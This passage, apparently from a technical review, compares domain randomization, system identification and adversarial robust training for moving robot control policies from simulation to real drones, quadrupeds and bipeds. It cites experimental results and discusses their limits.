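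Ferede and colleagues first estimated each drone's thrust, drag, motor response and other properties from manual flights. For each drone they trained policies with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% randomization, where 10% means every property varied by up to 10% in either direction. They also trained a "general" policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. They tested each policy in three 12-second flights on the real drone. The table gives the averages, with speeds in metres per second.

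| Randomization | 3-inch, gates passed | 3-inch, speed | 5-inch, gates passed | 5-inch, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 38.7 | 7.1 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 35.3 | 6.5 | 48.3 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 6.4 | 41.7 | 7.0 |
| General policy | 31.0 | 6.4 | 46.0 | 7.8 |

The policies without randomization did not transfer. In simulated copies of the same flights, they passed about 46 and 59 gates and earned more reward than any other policy. On the real drones they passed fewer than a quarter as many.

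A small amount of randomization was enough to prevent this failure, and more of it made the drones slower. Increasing randomization from 10% to 30% reduced the average speed by about 10% on the 3-inch drone and 19% on the 5-inch. It also narrowed the gap between simulation and reality. Policies with 10% randomization lost 23% to 24% of their simulated reward on the real drones, while those with 30% lost 12% to 15%. But the 10% policies still earned more reward in real flight because their simulated reward was higher.

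Each policy flew only three times, but the results were very consistent. The number of gates passed by any randomized policy varied by no more than one, even though the battery went from full to nearly empty over the three flights. Only one policy was trained per setting, so the ranking of the 10%, 20% and 30% policies is uncertain. The failure at 0% is better supported because it occurred on both drones.

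Ferede and colleagues also tested policies in simulation well outside their training range. The policy trained with 30% randomization for the 3-inch drone crashed in 99.8% of 1,000 runs on the 5-inch one. The estimated thrust coefficient was 14.3 for the 3-inch drone, so training included values up to 18.6, but the 5-inch drone's was 27.1. The general policy, trained on values from 10 to 30, crashed in 5.4% of runs on the 3-inch drone and 1.2% on the 5-inch one.

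A wider randomization range did not always produce a slower policy. On the real 5-inch drone, the general policy was faster and passed more gates than the one with 30% randomization. Memory had helped with the hand, but giving the drone policy its recent actions or states brought no clear improvement in simulation. Ferede and colleagues think this may be due to too little training.

### Measuring instead of randomizing

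Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, found that a policy trained without randomization could fly very accurately. They used the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, and measured its mass, inertia (resistance to rotation), motor response time, and propeller thrust at a given speed. They then trained policies with one of these four values randomized, set 30% too high, or both. The table gives the average distance from the intended path in centimetres, over three trials of ten figure-of-eight laps.

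| Property changed | Measured value | Measured, ±10% | Measured, ±30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 | failed | failed |
| Inertia | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor response time | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Randomizing any of the four parameters made the drone less accurate when the measurements were right. Randomization clearly helped in only one case, reducing the error with a wrong thrust value from 10.7 to 3.5 cm. Chen, Yu and colleagues flew a single policy for each setting, so some of the smaller differences could come from luck in training.

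The failure with the wrong mass shows that including the real robot in the training range is not always enough. A range of ±30% around a value that is 30% too high runs from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true mass, so the real drone was inside the range but close to its lower end. Average return gives little weight to cases near the edge. A worst-case objective would have given them more, but the experiment did not include one.

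The Crazyflie and the racing drones probably needed different amounts of randomization because they flew under very different conditions. In these tests, the Crazyflie's reference path had a top speed of 1.6 m/s, while the racing drones averaged 6 to 9 m/s. The Crazyflie policy also chose only the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and a conventional controller worked out the motor commands. Training penalized sudden changes in the policy's choices, and when a low-pass filter replaced this penalty, the drone failed at every speed.

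Direct control of the motors does not by itself make randomization necessary. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that sent commands straight to the motors of a newer Crazyflie. They used a carefully measured model, and the drone flew stably even with little or no randomization. Too much randomization made its control worse, and they recommend 10% to 20%. Their model leaves out air resistance, which they consider acceptable at speeds up to 3 m/s, but missing aerodynamics could make a model much less accurate at racing speeds. Unrandomized policies have also transferred to the Laikago, a four-legged walking robot.

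Lee recommends measuring the important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain, and some recent drone projects do much the same. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) measured its quadcopter precisely and randomized only the surroundings and properties that are hard to measure, such as aerodynamic coefficients. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used accurate models but still varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%, partly because individual drones differ. It also added delays of up to 40 milliseconds.

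Simulated tests are a poor guide to which properties to randomize. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) tested this on a small scale with a car trained to drift around a figure of eight. Leaving out random disturbances raised the success rate from 75% to 80% over 100 simulated trials, but only the policy trained with every randomization worked on the real car. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), however, found no clear benefit on the real robot from randomizing the strength of its motor control.

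### Average and worst-case methods on the same hardware

Two studies at the Technical University of Darmstadt compared domain randomization with methods closer to worst-case training. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested PPO trained in one simulator, SPOTA, and EPOpt, which learns from the worst fraction of its training environments. SPOTA maximizes average return over a set of random simulators, compares the resulting policy with others trained on new random sets, and repeats this with more simulators until the estimated loss from moving to a new simulator is small enough.

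The hardware tasks were to bring a ball to the centre of a tilting plate (40 runs per policy) and to balance a pole on a cart (10 runs per policy). The PPO policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they succeeded in only 2 runs with the ball and none with the pole. SPOTA and EPOpt both transferred in most runs. EPOpt's success is evidence that a method focused on bad cases can transfer to hardware. But SPOTA, which maximizes an average, also transferred, so the variety in training may be enough to explain both results. The unrandomized simulators used the manufacturer's figures rather than measurements of the actual machines, which may have contributed to PPO's failure.

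*Benchmarking Sim-2-Real Algorithms on Real-World Platforms* (Menzenbach, 2019), a bachelor's thesis, compared four methods on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing up and balance a pendulum attached to its end. Uniform domain randomization, which draws simulator parameters from fixed ranges, with every value equally likely, succeeded in 100% of the hardware runs. Active domain randomization, which trains extra agents to propose simulators that behave noticeably differently from the nominal one, succeeded in 83%. PPO without randomization and an adversarial method called ARPL never succeeded. The thesis doesn't report the number of runs, so the gap between the two randomization methods could come from a single failed run.

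ARPL solved the task in every run of the nominal simulator, but on the real pendulum it applied very high voltages and failed immediately. This is weak evidence against worst-case training, because ARPL's adversary changes the simulation to make the policy's motor commands larger, on the theory that large commands cause instability, instead of directly minimizing the return. The policy also receives the pendulum's physical properties as inputs, and these are not known exactly for a real device. Menzenbach suggests that the disturbances in training may have been too large, or that the method needed more tuning.

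## The Laikago quadruped: transfer without randomization

Policies for the four-legged Laikago, like those for the carefully measured Crazyflie, transferred without the varied training that the robot hand and the racing drones needed. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies that walked on the real robot with no randomization in training and no search for better settings afterwards. Another team had recently failed to do this with the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices in the controller, soft joints and an estimate of the body's velocity. When they undid either choice, the policies failed to transfer, even with randomization.

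### The earlier failure

In *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020) trained the Laikago to copy ten motions, some recorded from a dog and some drawn by animators. They trained three policies for each motion and method, and ran each policy five times on the robot. Scores range from 0 to 1.

Policies trained without randomization copied the motions well in simulation, but most failed on the robot. Scores fell from 0.84 to 0.13 for pacing and from 0.75 to 0.17 for trotting. Only stepping in place scored almost as well on the robot, at 0.82. Domain randomization raised the robot's score on all ten motions, to 0.35 for pacing and 0.47 for trotting, but the robot still tended to fall during the more dynamic motions. The best results mostly came from adaptive policies that Peng and colleagues tuned over about 50 trials on the robot.

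### A soft controller that knows its speed

Xie and colleagues gave their policy a rough sketch of each gait, in which the feet rise and fall in smooth curves while the body moves at constant speed. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs swing together. In a pace, the two legs on the same side do. The policy, a small neural network, adds corrections to the joint angles in the sketch, and a simple rule turns the result into motor torque:

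torque = 40 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.5 × joint speed

The number 40 is the gain, which sets how hard a motor pulls towards its target. A joint 0.1 radians off target gets a torque of 4 newton-metres. Peng and colleagues had used a gain of 220, which would give 22 newton-metres for the same error.

The policy also receives the velocity of the robot's body, which Peng and colleagues had left out. A simulator gives this velocity exactly, but the real robot has to estimate it from its accelerometers, joint sensors and foot contacts. The estimate drifts, so Xie and colleagues corrected it by hand during the runs to stop the robot wandering. This correction is a small adjustment on the robot, far less than a search over 50 trials.

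### Tests without randomization

Xie and colleagues trained all the policies in the next table in a single simulated environment, then tested them by increasing one disturbance at a time until the robot fell. They added mass to the body (a box of bricks on the real robot), lowered the gain, delayed the commands, pushed the robot sideways for five seconds, or sent it up or down a slope. A policy passed if it kept the robot upright for more than ten seconds, even if it did not follow the commanded speed. The table gives the limits the policies reached, with standard deviations over three policies per gait in simulation.

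| Test | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most added mass (kg) | 9 ± 3 | 10 | 20 ± 3 | 8 |
| Lowest gain | 27 ± 2 | 27 | 23 ± 1 | 30 |
| Longest delay (ms) | 17 ± 1 | 16 | 17 ± 1 | 16 |
| Strongest push (N) | 50 ± 7 | not measured | 43 ± 2 | not measured |
| Steepest climb (degrees) | 11 ± 1 | 4 | 13 ± 1 | 4 |
| Steepest descent (degrees) | 6 ± 0 | 6 | 11 ± 0 | 6 |

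The policies probably transferred because these limits were much larger than the simulator's errors. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the real delay is usually under 4 milliseconds, about a quarter of what the policies could tolerate.

The simulator predicted the trotting policy's limits well, except on climbs, but overestimated the pacing policy's limits in nearly every test. Pacing carried 20 kg in simulation, twice as much as trotting, but 8 kg on the robot, where trotting carried 10 kg. Xie and colleagues tested only one policy per gait on the hardware, to avoid damaging it, so the 2 kg difference between the gaits on the robot could be chance. Pacing's drop from 20 to 8 kg is less likely to be chance, because it is four times the standard deviation between simulated policies. The researchers did not test slippery floors, because friction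 had not caused them much trouble in practice.

### Undoing the two choices

To find out why the earlier team had failed, Xie and colleagues changed their own controller to resemble the earlier one. They trained pacing policies without the body's velocity, and trotting policies with a gain of 160. (A gain of 220 could make the robot unstable.) They trained each altered controller with and without randomization over these ranges:

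- mass from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal value;
- inertia from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value;
- gain up to 20 above or below its normal value;
- delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

They left pushes and slopes out of training to see whether randomizing some quantities affects robustness to others. The table gives the limits in simulation, again over three policies per row, and the outcome on the robot.

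| Policy | Mass (kg) | Lowest gain | Delay (ms) | Push (N) | Climb (°) | Descent (°) | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original | 20 ± 3 | 23 ± 1 | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | 13 ± 1 | 11 ± 0 | worked |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 ± 0 | 24 ± 2 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | 4 ± 0 | 7 ± 0 | failed |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 ± 4 | 30 ± 2 | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | 4 ± 1 | 9 ± 1 | failed |
| Trot, original | 9 ± 3 | 27 ± 2 | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | 11 ± 1 | 6 ± 0 | worked |
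| Trot, gain 160 | 18 ± 12 | | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | 10 ± 0 | 5 ± 3 | failed |
| Trot, gain 160, randomized | 8 ± 1 | | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | 12 ± 1 | 1 ± 0 | failed |

Without the velocity estimate, the pacing robot could not control its sideways movement and often fell over sideways. It still failed in much the same way after training with sideways pushes. Varied training can teach a policy to use its inputs better but can't provide a missing measurement.

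The stiff trotting policies failed because they depended on each foot landing at the right moment. If a foot had not yet touched the ground when it was supposed to bear weight, the leg sometimes kicked backwards. With a gain of 160, the joints follow their targets closely, so the policy in effect controls where each leg goes, and the leg can't give way if it meets the ground early. With a gain of 40, the joints stay far from their targets, so the policy in effect controls how hard each leg pushes, and the limited force lets the leg give way.

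### What randomization did to pushes and slopes

Randomization made the robot less resistant to pushes, which were absent from training. The strongest push it could withstand fell from 22 to 13 newtons for pacing, a drop of about three standard errors, and from 18 to 12 newtons for trotting, a drop of about one standard error. Results on slopes were mixed. Pacing policies trained with randomization could descend slightly steeper slopes and climb equally steep ones. Randomized trotting policies could climb slightly steeper slopes, but the steepest slope they could descend fell from 5 degrees to 1.

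More surprisingly, randomization also made policies less robust to two of the quantities it varied. The pacing policies trained with randomization carried half as much extra mass as those trained without it. They also fell when the gain dropped below 30, even though they had trained with gains from 20 to 60. The only large improvement was in tolerance to delay. Policies trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds withstood about 40, so they handled a larger shift of a kind they had trained on.

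Xie and colleagues suggest that the policies became too cautious because they had to cope with long delays. A robot acting on old information has to avoid the quick corrections that help when someone pushes it. This is plausible, but the experiment varied all four quantities together, so it can't show which of them caused the harm. When the team randomized only the delay, the delay the policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. They did not report how that policy responded to pushes, which would have tested their explanation.

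The push test also best predicted which controllers would work on the hardware. The two that worked withstood pushes of at least 43 newtons in simulation, and the four that failed withstood at most 22. By contrast, the stiff trotting policy carried twice as much mass in simulation as the original one and still failed on the robot, as did the policies with the greatest tolerance for delay. Six controllers are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a policy can comfortably pass a simulated robustness test and still fail to transfer.

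### Neither necessary nor sufficient?

Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer in some settings. Their robot walked with both gaits without it, which shows that it isn't always necessary. But they tested only moderate walking gaits, and they warn that the gap between simulation and reality will probably be larger for running and jumping. They also note that transfer required a better motor model on the four-legged ANYmal and randomized delays on the Minitaur, which has long delays in its control loop.

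The evidence that randomization is not sufficient comes from two flawed controllers and one set of ranges. Randomizing other properties, such as ground height or contact timing, might have helped the stiff controller. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) provide further support in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion*, which tests the Darwin OP2, a small two-legged robot. They estimated ranges for the robot's properties from recorded movements and trained a policy over those ranges. It took cautious steps and lost its balance before reaching the edge of a board 0.8 metres away. Only a policy tuned in 25 trials on the robot reached the edge. The policy that lost its balance had no direct measurement of the body's velocity, and neither did the altered pacing controllers that failed on the Laikago.

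The claim that randomization is useless or harmful is weaker, because most of the evidence for it comes from controllers that didn't work anyway. For the original controller, the only harm Xie and colleagues report from randomizing everything is a drop in the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Peng and colleagues' results also count against the claim. Their controller was stiff and had no velocity estimate, and randomization improved its score on the real robot in every motion, though it did not prevent falls. They used a different simulator and different randomization ranges, which included friction and delays of up to 40 milliseconds.

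None of these experiments used worst-case training, but they matter for interpreting experiments that do. If a nominal policy fails because the robot's joints are too stiff, a robust method that partly compensates will look very valuable, even though changing one number in the controller might have helped more.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

More recent work on legged robots has focused on system identification, which adjusts a simulator's parameters until its movements match recordings of the real robot. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, give the strongest support to Xie and colleagues. They hang a robot in the air, record its joints swinging back and forth at increasing speed for 20 to 60 seconds, and search for the parameters that best reproduce the recording. For a robot with 12 joints, they fit 49 parameters: the inertia, damping, friction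 and angle offset of each joint, and one overall delay.

Policies trained on the fitted simulators transferred to three main four-legged robots, including ANYmal, without randomization of the fitted properties. The team also used the method on about ten other robots. The team's controllers share both features that mattered on the Laikago, low gains and an estimate of body velocity. They still randomized pushes, ground friction and terrain during training, so their results support leaving out variation in the robot but not in its surroundings. They did not compare their policies with ones trained on randomized joints.

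Measuring each part separately may not be enough. On one robot, the fitted inertia of a joint was about four times the value expected from the motor alone. A designer who relied on the expected value would have needed a very wide randomization range to include the fitted one.

Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, isolated the effect of a better joint model. They trained two policies without randomization for a small walking robot, the miniPi. One used the simulator's default values for joint inertia, friction and damping, and the other used fitted values. Over ten runs of seven seconds each, the policy trained with fitted values walked an average of 1.64 metres, compared with 1.12 for the other, and turned an average of 27 degrees away from the intended direction, compared with 109. These differences are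 large relative to the variation between runs, but there was only one policy of each kind. The experiment also doesn't show whether randomization would have corrected the same fault, because neither policy used it.

### Wider ranges against a better model

In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on hardware, using the four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kg and the humanoid G1. They trained the ordinary policy on the standard model, with the payload included and moderate randomization, and a second policy with randomization ranges about twice as wide. They trained two more policies on fitted models with the moderate ranges. The first model was fitted to recordings of varied movements, and the second fit added movements chosen to reveal as much as possible about the robot.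 The table gives each policy's error on the real robot as a multiple of the ordinary policy's.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following a speed | Following a tilt | Humanoid, following a speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Fitted model, first stage | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Fitted model, second stage | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | not tested |

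Wider ranges made the robots less accurate in four of the five tasks, most of all in the jumps. This agrees with the Laikago results and extends them to more dynamic movements. The fitted models reduced the error in every task, but this doesn't show that randomization is unnecessary, because every policy in the comparison used some.

The fitted models also had the advantage of including torque loss, which the standard model left out. Real motors deliver less torque than commanded near their limits, 20% to 26% less on the Go2's upper and lower leg joints. The wide ranges covered the body's mass, balance and inertia, so widening them did not represent weaker motors. In a separate test, the best motor model reduced the error by 45% in the forward jump and 24% in the turning jump, so modeling the motors probably accounts for much of the fitted models' benefit.

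A fitted model can predict well even if its physical parameters are wrong. For a 4.7 kg payload, the fit added only 2.4 kg to the robot's mass, and it raised some inertia values more than the payload could explain. These errors may partly cancel in movements like those in the recordings, but they might not in others.

Many designers combine the two approaches. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training for the Unitree Go1 with varied mass and friction, random pushes, and a neural network that models the real motors. The team had significant trouble with transfer before it added the motor network.

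### A heavy load and an oiled floor

System identification can also fail badly. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg under two severe changes, a 15 kg load and a very slippery floor. The narrow randomization ranges (loads up to 3 kg, friction no lower than 0.4) included neither change, while the wide ranges (loads up to 20 kg, friction down to 0.05) included both. For system identification, the team fitted the load and friction to recordings made under the changed conditions. Their own method trains a neural network to predict the robot's movements, updates it with the same recordings, and retrains the policy inside the updated network. The table gives success rates in a second simulator, averaged over three training runs.

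| Training | 15 kg load | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive policy, wide ranges | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Updated neural network | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained on wide ranges walked on its knees rather than falling over. This kept it stable across the whole range, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because they wanted upright walking. The adaptive policy, trained on the same ranges, mostly stayed upright, so the ranges themselves did not rule out normal walking. The first policy failed because it had to use one fixed gait for every load and floor.

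System identification worked for the load but estimated the friction at 0.89 when it was 0.25. The policy then trained for a floor with good grip and failed on the slippery one. The estimate was wrong possibly because friction affects the movement only when a foot slips. While a foot holds, a simulator with any sufficiently high friction reproduces the recording equally well. Joint inertia is easier to fit because it affects every movement.

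On the real robot, the narrow policy failed in every trial. After retraining in the updated network, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. Dai and colleagues did not test the wide-range or system identification policies on the real robot. Their method needed about 30 minutes of recordings from the robot under each new condition, so it can prepare a robot for a known, lasting change but not for an unexpected patch of oil.

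## Quadrupeds on hardware: worst-case training against adaptation

When conditions change without warning, a robot's policy must either recognize the change and adjust almost immediately, or already produce a gait that tolerates it. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared these two approaches on the four-legged Unitree Go2. In three difficult tests, a policy trained against an adversary reached the goal in 12 of 15 runs, while an adaptive policy reached it in 2. In simulation, the adaptive policy did better when conditions stayed within the training ranges. Two hardware experiments from 2025 also favour worst-case training on difficult ground, although the most cautious policy was not always the best.

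### A blind robot in mud and moss

The adaptive policy in that comparison follows a method that Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used on the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. Their controller used no cameras or laser scanners, so the robot had to sense the ground through its legs. They trained the controller in two stages, an approach called teacher-student training.

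The teacher is a policy that runs only in simulation, where it receives information that a real robot can't measure, such as the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any push on the body. One part of the teacher's network condenses this information into a short list of numbers, l̄, and the rest combines l̄ with ordinary sensor readings to choose an action, ā.

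The student receives only readings that the real robot has, from the last two seconds. It produces its own list l and action a, and training minimizes

(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

The student therefore learns to infer the ground and the forces from the body's recent motion. The student controls the simulated robot during this stage while the teacher supplies the correct answers, so it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. Only the student runs on the real robot.

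In simulation, a student trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher never learned to balance and walk. When a sideways force of 50 newtons acted on the robot for five seconds, a student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than one that received only the latest readings.

The simulated ground was always rigid and consisted of hills, steps and stairs. Lee and colleagues varied the friction, pushed the robot and added noise to its sensors. They kept the terrain at a difficulty where the robot succeeded between 50% and 90% of the time. Training maximized average return, so this is a form of domain randomization with an adaptive policy rather than worst-case training.

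Outdoors, they compared the controller with a conventional one. Energy use in the table is the mechanical work per unit of weight and distance.

| Ground | Speed, learned (m/s) | Speed, conventional (m/s) | Energy cost, learned | Energy cost, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.452 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.625 |
| Mud | 0.338 | 0.197 | 0.692 | 0.931 |
| Vegetation | 0.248 | no result | 1.23 | no result |

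The learned controller never failed in these tests. The conventional one failed often, and the table overstates its performance because the figures cover only the stretches where it walked. The learned controller also crossed snow and running water, for which Lee and colleagues give no measurements.

The simulator had no soft ground or plants that catch the legs, so these are shifts in kind, and the results are good evidence that a policy can cope with them. A likely reason is that different causes can have similar effects on the body. Mud holding a foot disturbs the joints in much the same way as a step catching it, and the student had learned to respond to that disturbance. After its left front foot hit a 16.8 cm step, for example, the robot lifted that foot up to 22.5 cm, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground.

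The robot also carried a 10 kg payload, about 23% of its total weight, which was never simulated in training. With this load, it could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the conventional controller could not cross any step.

These comparisons don't show how much the varied training contributed. The conventional controller relied on a mathematical model of the robot and involved no reinforcement learning, so it differed from the learned controller in almost every way. To isolate the effect of the varied training, Lee and colleagues would have had to test a second learned policy in the same mud, one with the same memory but trained without the varied terrain and pushes. They compared learned policies with one another only in simulation.

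### Finding the pushes that random tests miss

The robust policy in *GRAM* comes from a different line of work on ANYmal. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to make walking robots fall. In a first test, it could push a simulated robot running a simple policy with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. A policy trained with random pushes of the same size withstood more force than one trained without them, but an adversary trained against it could still make the robot fall.

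Shi and colleagues then attacked a controller that had performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt and alter the operator's commands. It made both the simulated and the real robot fall when the tilt errors could reach 3 degrees, but neither fell when the limit was 2 degrees. The attack was realistic, because the tilt estimate was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees even without an adversary, on a flat indoor floor.

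To repair the controller, they continued its training in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. The adversary could now also apply small forces to the feet. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple the robot, even with tilt errors of 5 degrees. The repaired controller followed speed commands about as accurately as before, and its error changed by less than 0.01 m/s on four types of simulated terrain.

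The real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost it. The mattress test suggests that the benefit extends to conditions that differ in kind from those in training, but Shi and colleagues do not report how many times they ran it. They also did not give the original controller the same amount of extra training with random disturbances alone.

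### How GRAM combines the two modes

Queeney and colleagues wanted one policy that adapts in familiar conditions and becomes cautious in unfamiliar ones. Their policy receives the usual sensor readings plus eight numbers, z, that describe the environment. As in Lee and colleagues' method, a teacher computes z from the true friction, mass and so on, and a second network learns to estimate it from recent movement. Queeney and colleagues use the last 16 control steps, about a third of a second.

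One value of z, with all eight numbers at zero, is reserved for the robust mode. Training alternates between two arrangements:

- in adaptive training, the policy receives the teacher's z and nothing pushes the robot;
- in robust training, z is zero and an adversary pushes the robot forwards, backwards or sideways during 5% of the data collection.

The adversary, like the one in RARL, learns to lower the policy's return. It chooses the direction of each push, and the change in the robot's speed from a push grows from 0 to 1 m/s during training. Each simulated robot switches between the two arrangements from one training round to the next, so a single run can include both.

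On the real robot, the policy has to decide how far to trust its estimate of z. The estimating network takes a random input along with the recent movements. Training teaches it to give the right answer for familiar movements whatever the random input is. For unfamiliar movements, where it has had no such training, different random inputs tend to produce different answers. At each step, the network makes eight estimates and computes their variance v, added up over the eight numbers in z. The weight on the adaptive mode is then

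α = exp(−β × max(v − δ, 0))

and the policy receives α times the average estimate. When α is 1, the policy is fully adaptive. As α approaches 0, z approaches zero and the policy moves into its robust mode.

Queeney and colleagues set δ so that α is 1 in 90% of familiar steps, and β so that α falls to 0.01 at the 99th percentile of v. Suppose the 90th and 99th percentiles of v are 1 and 2. Then β is about 4.6, and α is 0.5 when v is 1.15 and 0.1 when v is 1.5, so the change between modes is quite abrupt. They chose both settings using only data from the training ranges, whereas the choice of radius in DR-SAC used information about the tests.

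### Inside and outside the training range

Every policy trained on flat, solid ground with the same modest variation:

- friction from 0.05 to 4.5 times normal;
- added mass from −1 to 3 kg;
- the strength of each motor from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal;
- errors of up to 0.1 radians in the measured joint angles.

The simulated tests had three levels. The familiar level stayed within these ranges. The moderate level added one of four changes: 6 kg of mass, a 5-degree slope, ground with 5 cm of roughness, or a frozen back hip. The severe level used 9 kg, a 10-degree slope, 10 cm of roughness, or a frozen joint chosen at random. The table gives average scores for following speed commands, where 1 is the best possible.

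| Policy | Familiar | Moderate change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.03 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| Robust | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.01 |
| Combined (GRAM) | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |

Robust training scored 0.06 lower than domain randomization in familiar conditions, the same under moderate changes, and 0.16 higher under severe ones. Adaptation scored almost the same as domain randomization at every level of change.

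The extra mass is a shift in degree, while the slopes, rough ground and frozen joints are shifts in kind. Since three of the four severe changes are shifts in kind, the robust policy probably did better on at least some of them, although the averages don't separate the two types. The slopes are less of a change for the robust policy than for the others, because a 10-degree slope pulls the robot downhill with about 17% of its weight, somewhat like a steady push.

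When training included at most 3 kg of added mass, the robust policy beat both the adaptive and the domain randomization policies on the 9 kg test. Queeney and colleagues also extended the training range to 9 kg. The adaptive policy then became the best of the four on that test, and the robust policy was too cautious. Which approach performs better can therefore depend on whether the designer foresaw the change.

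The combined policy scored highest of the four at the moderate level and close to the best at the familiar and severe levels. But little of this is due to its measure of uncertainty. The same training without the uncertainty-based switch scored 0.93, 0.80 and 0.55 at the three levels, so the switch added only 0.03 under severe changes. Under severe changes, two separately trained policies with a switch between them scored 0.41, no better than the adaptive policy alone, and a policy trained with only one kind of training in each run scored 0.46.

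So mixing the two kinds of training within a run seems to matter more than detecting unfamiliar conditions. This is probably because the adaptive mode then often takes over just after a push, when the robot is off balance, and so learns to recover too.

### 105 trials on the Go2

Each of three policies had to walk the real robot 6 metres at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, five times in each of seven tests. All three reached the goal every time in the four easier tests. The table gives average times for those tests and the number of successful runs for the three harder ones.

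| Test | Change from training | Combined | Robust | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level floor | none intended | 7.95 s | 8.07 s | 8.62 s |
| Frozen back hip | in kind | 7.70 s | 8.79 s | 9.33 s |
| 5-degree descent | in kind | 6.97 s | 7.05 s | 7.05 s |
| 5-degree climb | in kind | 10.03 s | 10.92 s | 12.51 s |
| 9 kg payload | in degree | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery whiteboard | sudden drop in friction | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
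| Ramp onto foam | in kind | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

If the robust and adaptive policies were equally good in the harder tests, a split at least as favourable to the robust policy as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 3,000 times. Nearly all of the difference comes from the payload and the foam. The foam result is the clearest hardware evidence that training against pushes can help with a shift in kind, though it rests on five runs per policy. The whiteboard is harder to classify because its friction was probably within the very wide training range, but the robot met it in the middle of a run. Many of the adaptive policy's failures came when the robot first stepped onto the whiteboard or the foam.

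The robust policy's loss of performance in familiar conditions did not appear on the hardware. It was about half a second faster than the adaptive policy on the level floor, which was meant to match training. Queeney and colleagues attribute this to the gap between simulator and robot. If they are right, even an ordinary laboratory floor was partly outside the training range, and the simulated score of 0.94 overstated how well the adaptive policy could perform there. The robust policy's caution still led to failures in the harder tests, where its wide gait got the robot stuck.

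The combined policy's perfect record is not conclusive evidence that it is better than the robust policy. The two policies had three failures in their 30 harder runs, all by the robust policy. If the combined policy were no better, that split would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

Queeney and colleagues did not run the domain randomization policy on the robot, and they tested no policy trained without variation. A policy trained without variation can't be assumed to fail, because the Laikago had walked with one. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) also reports that an unrandomized policy did well on slopes in a facility that imitates the lunar surface, while a policy trained with varied friction fell in some trials.

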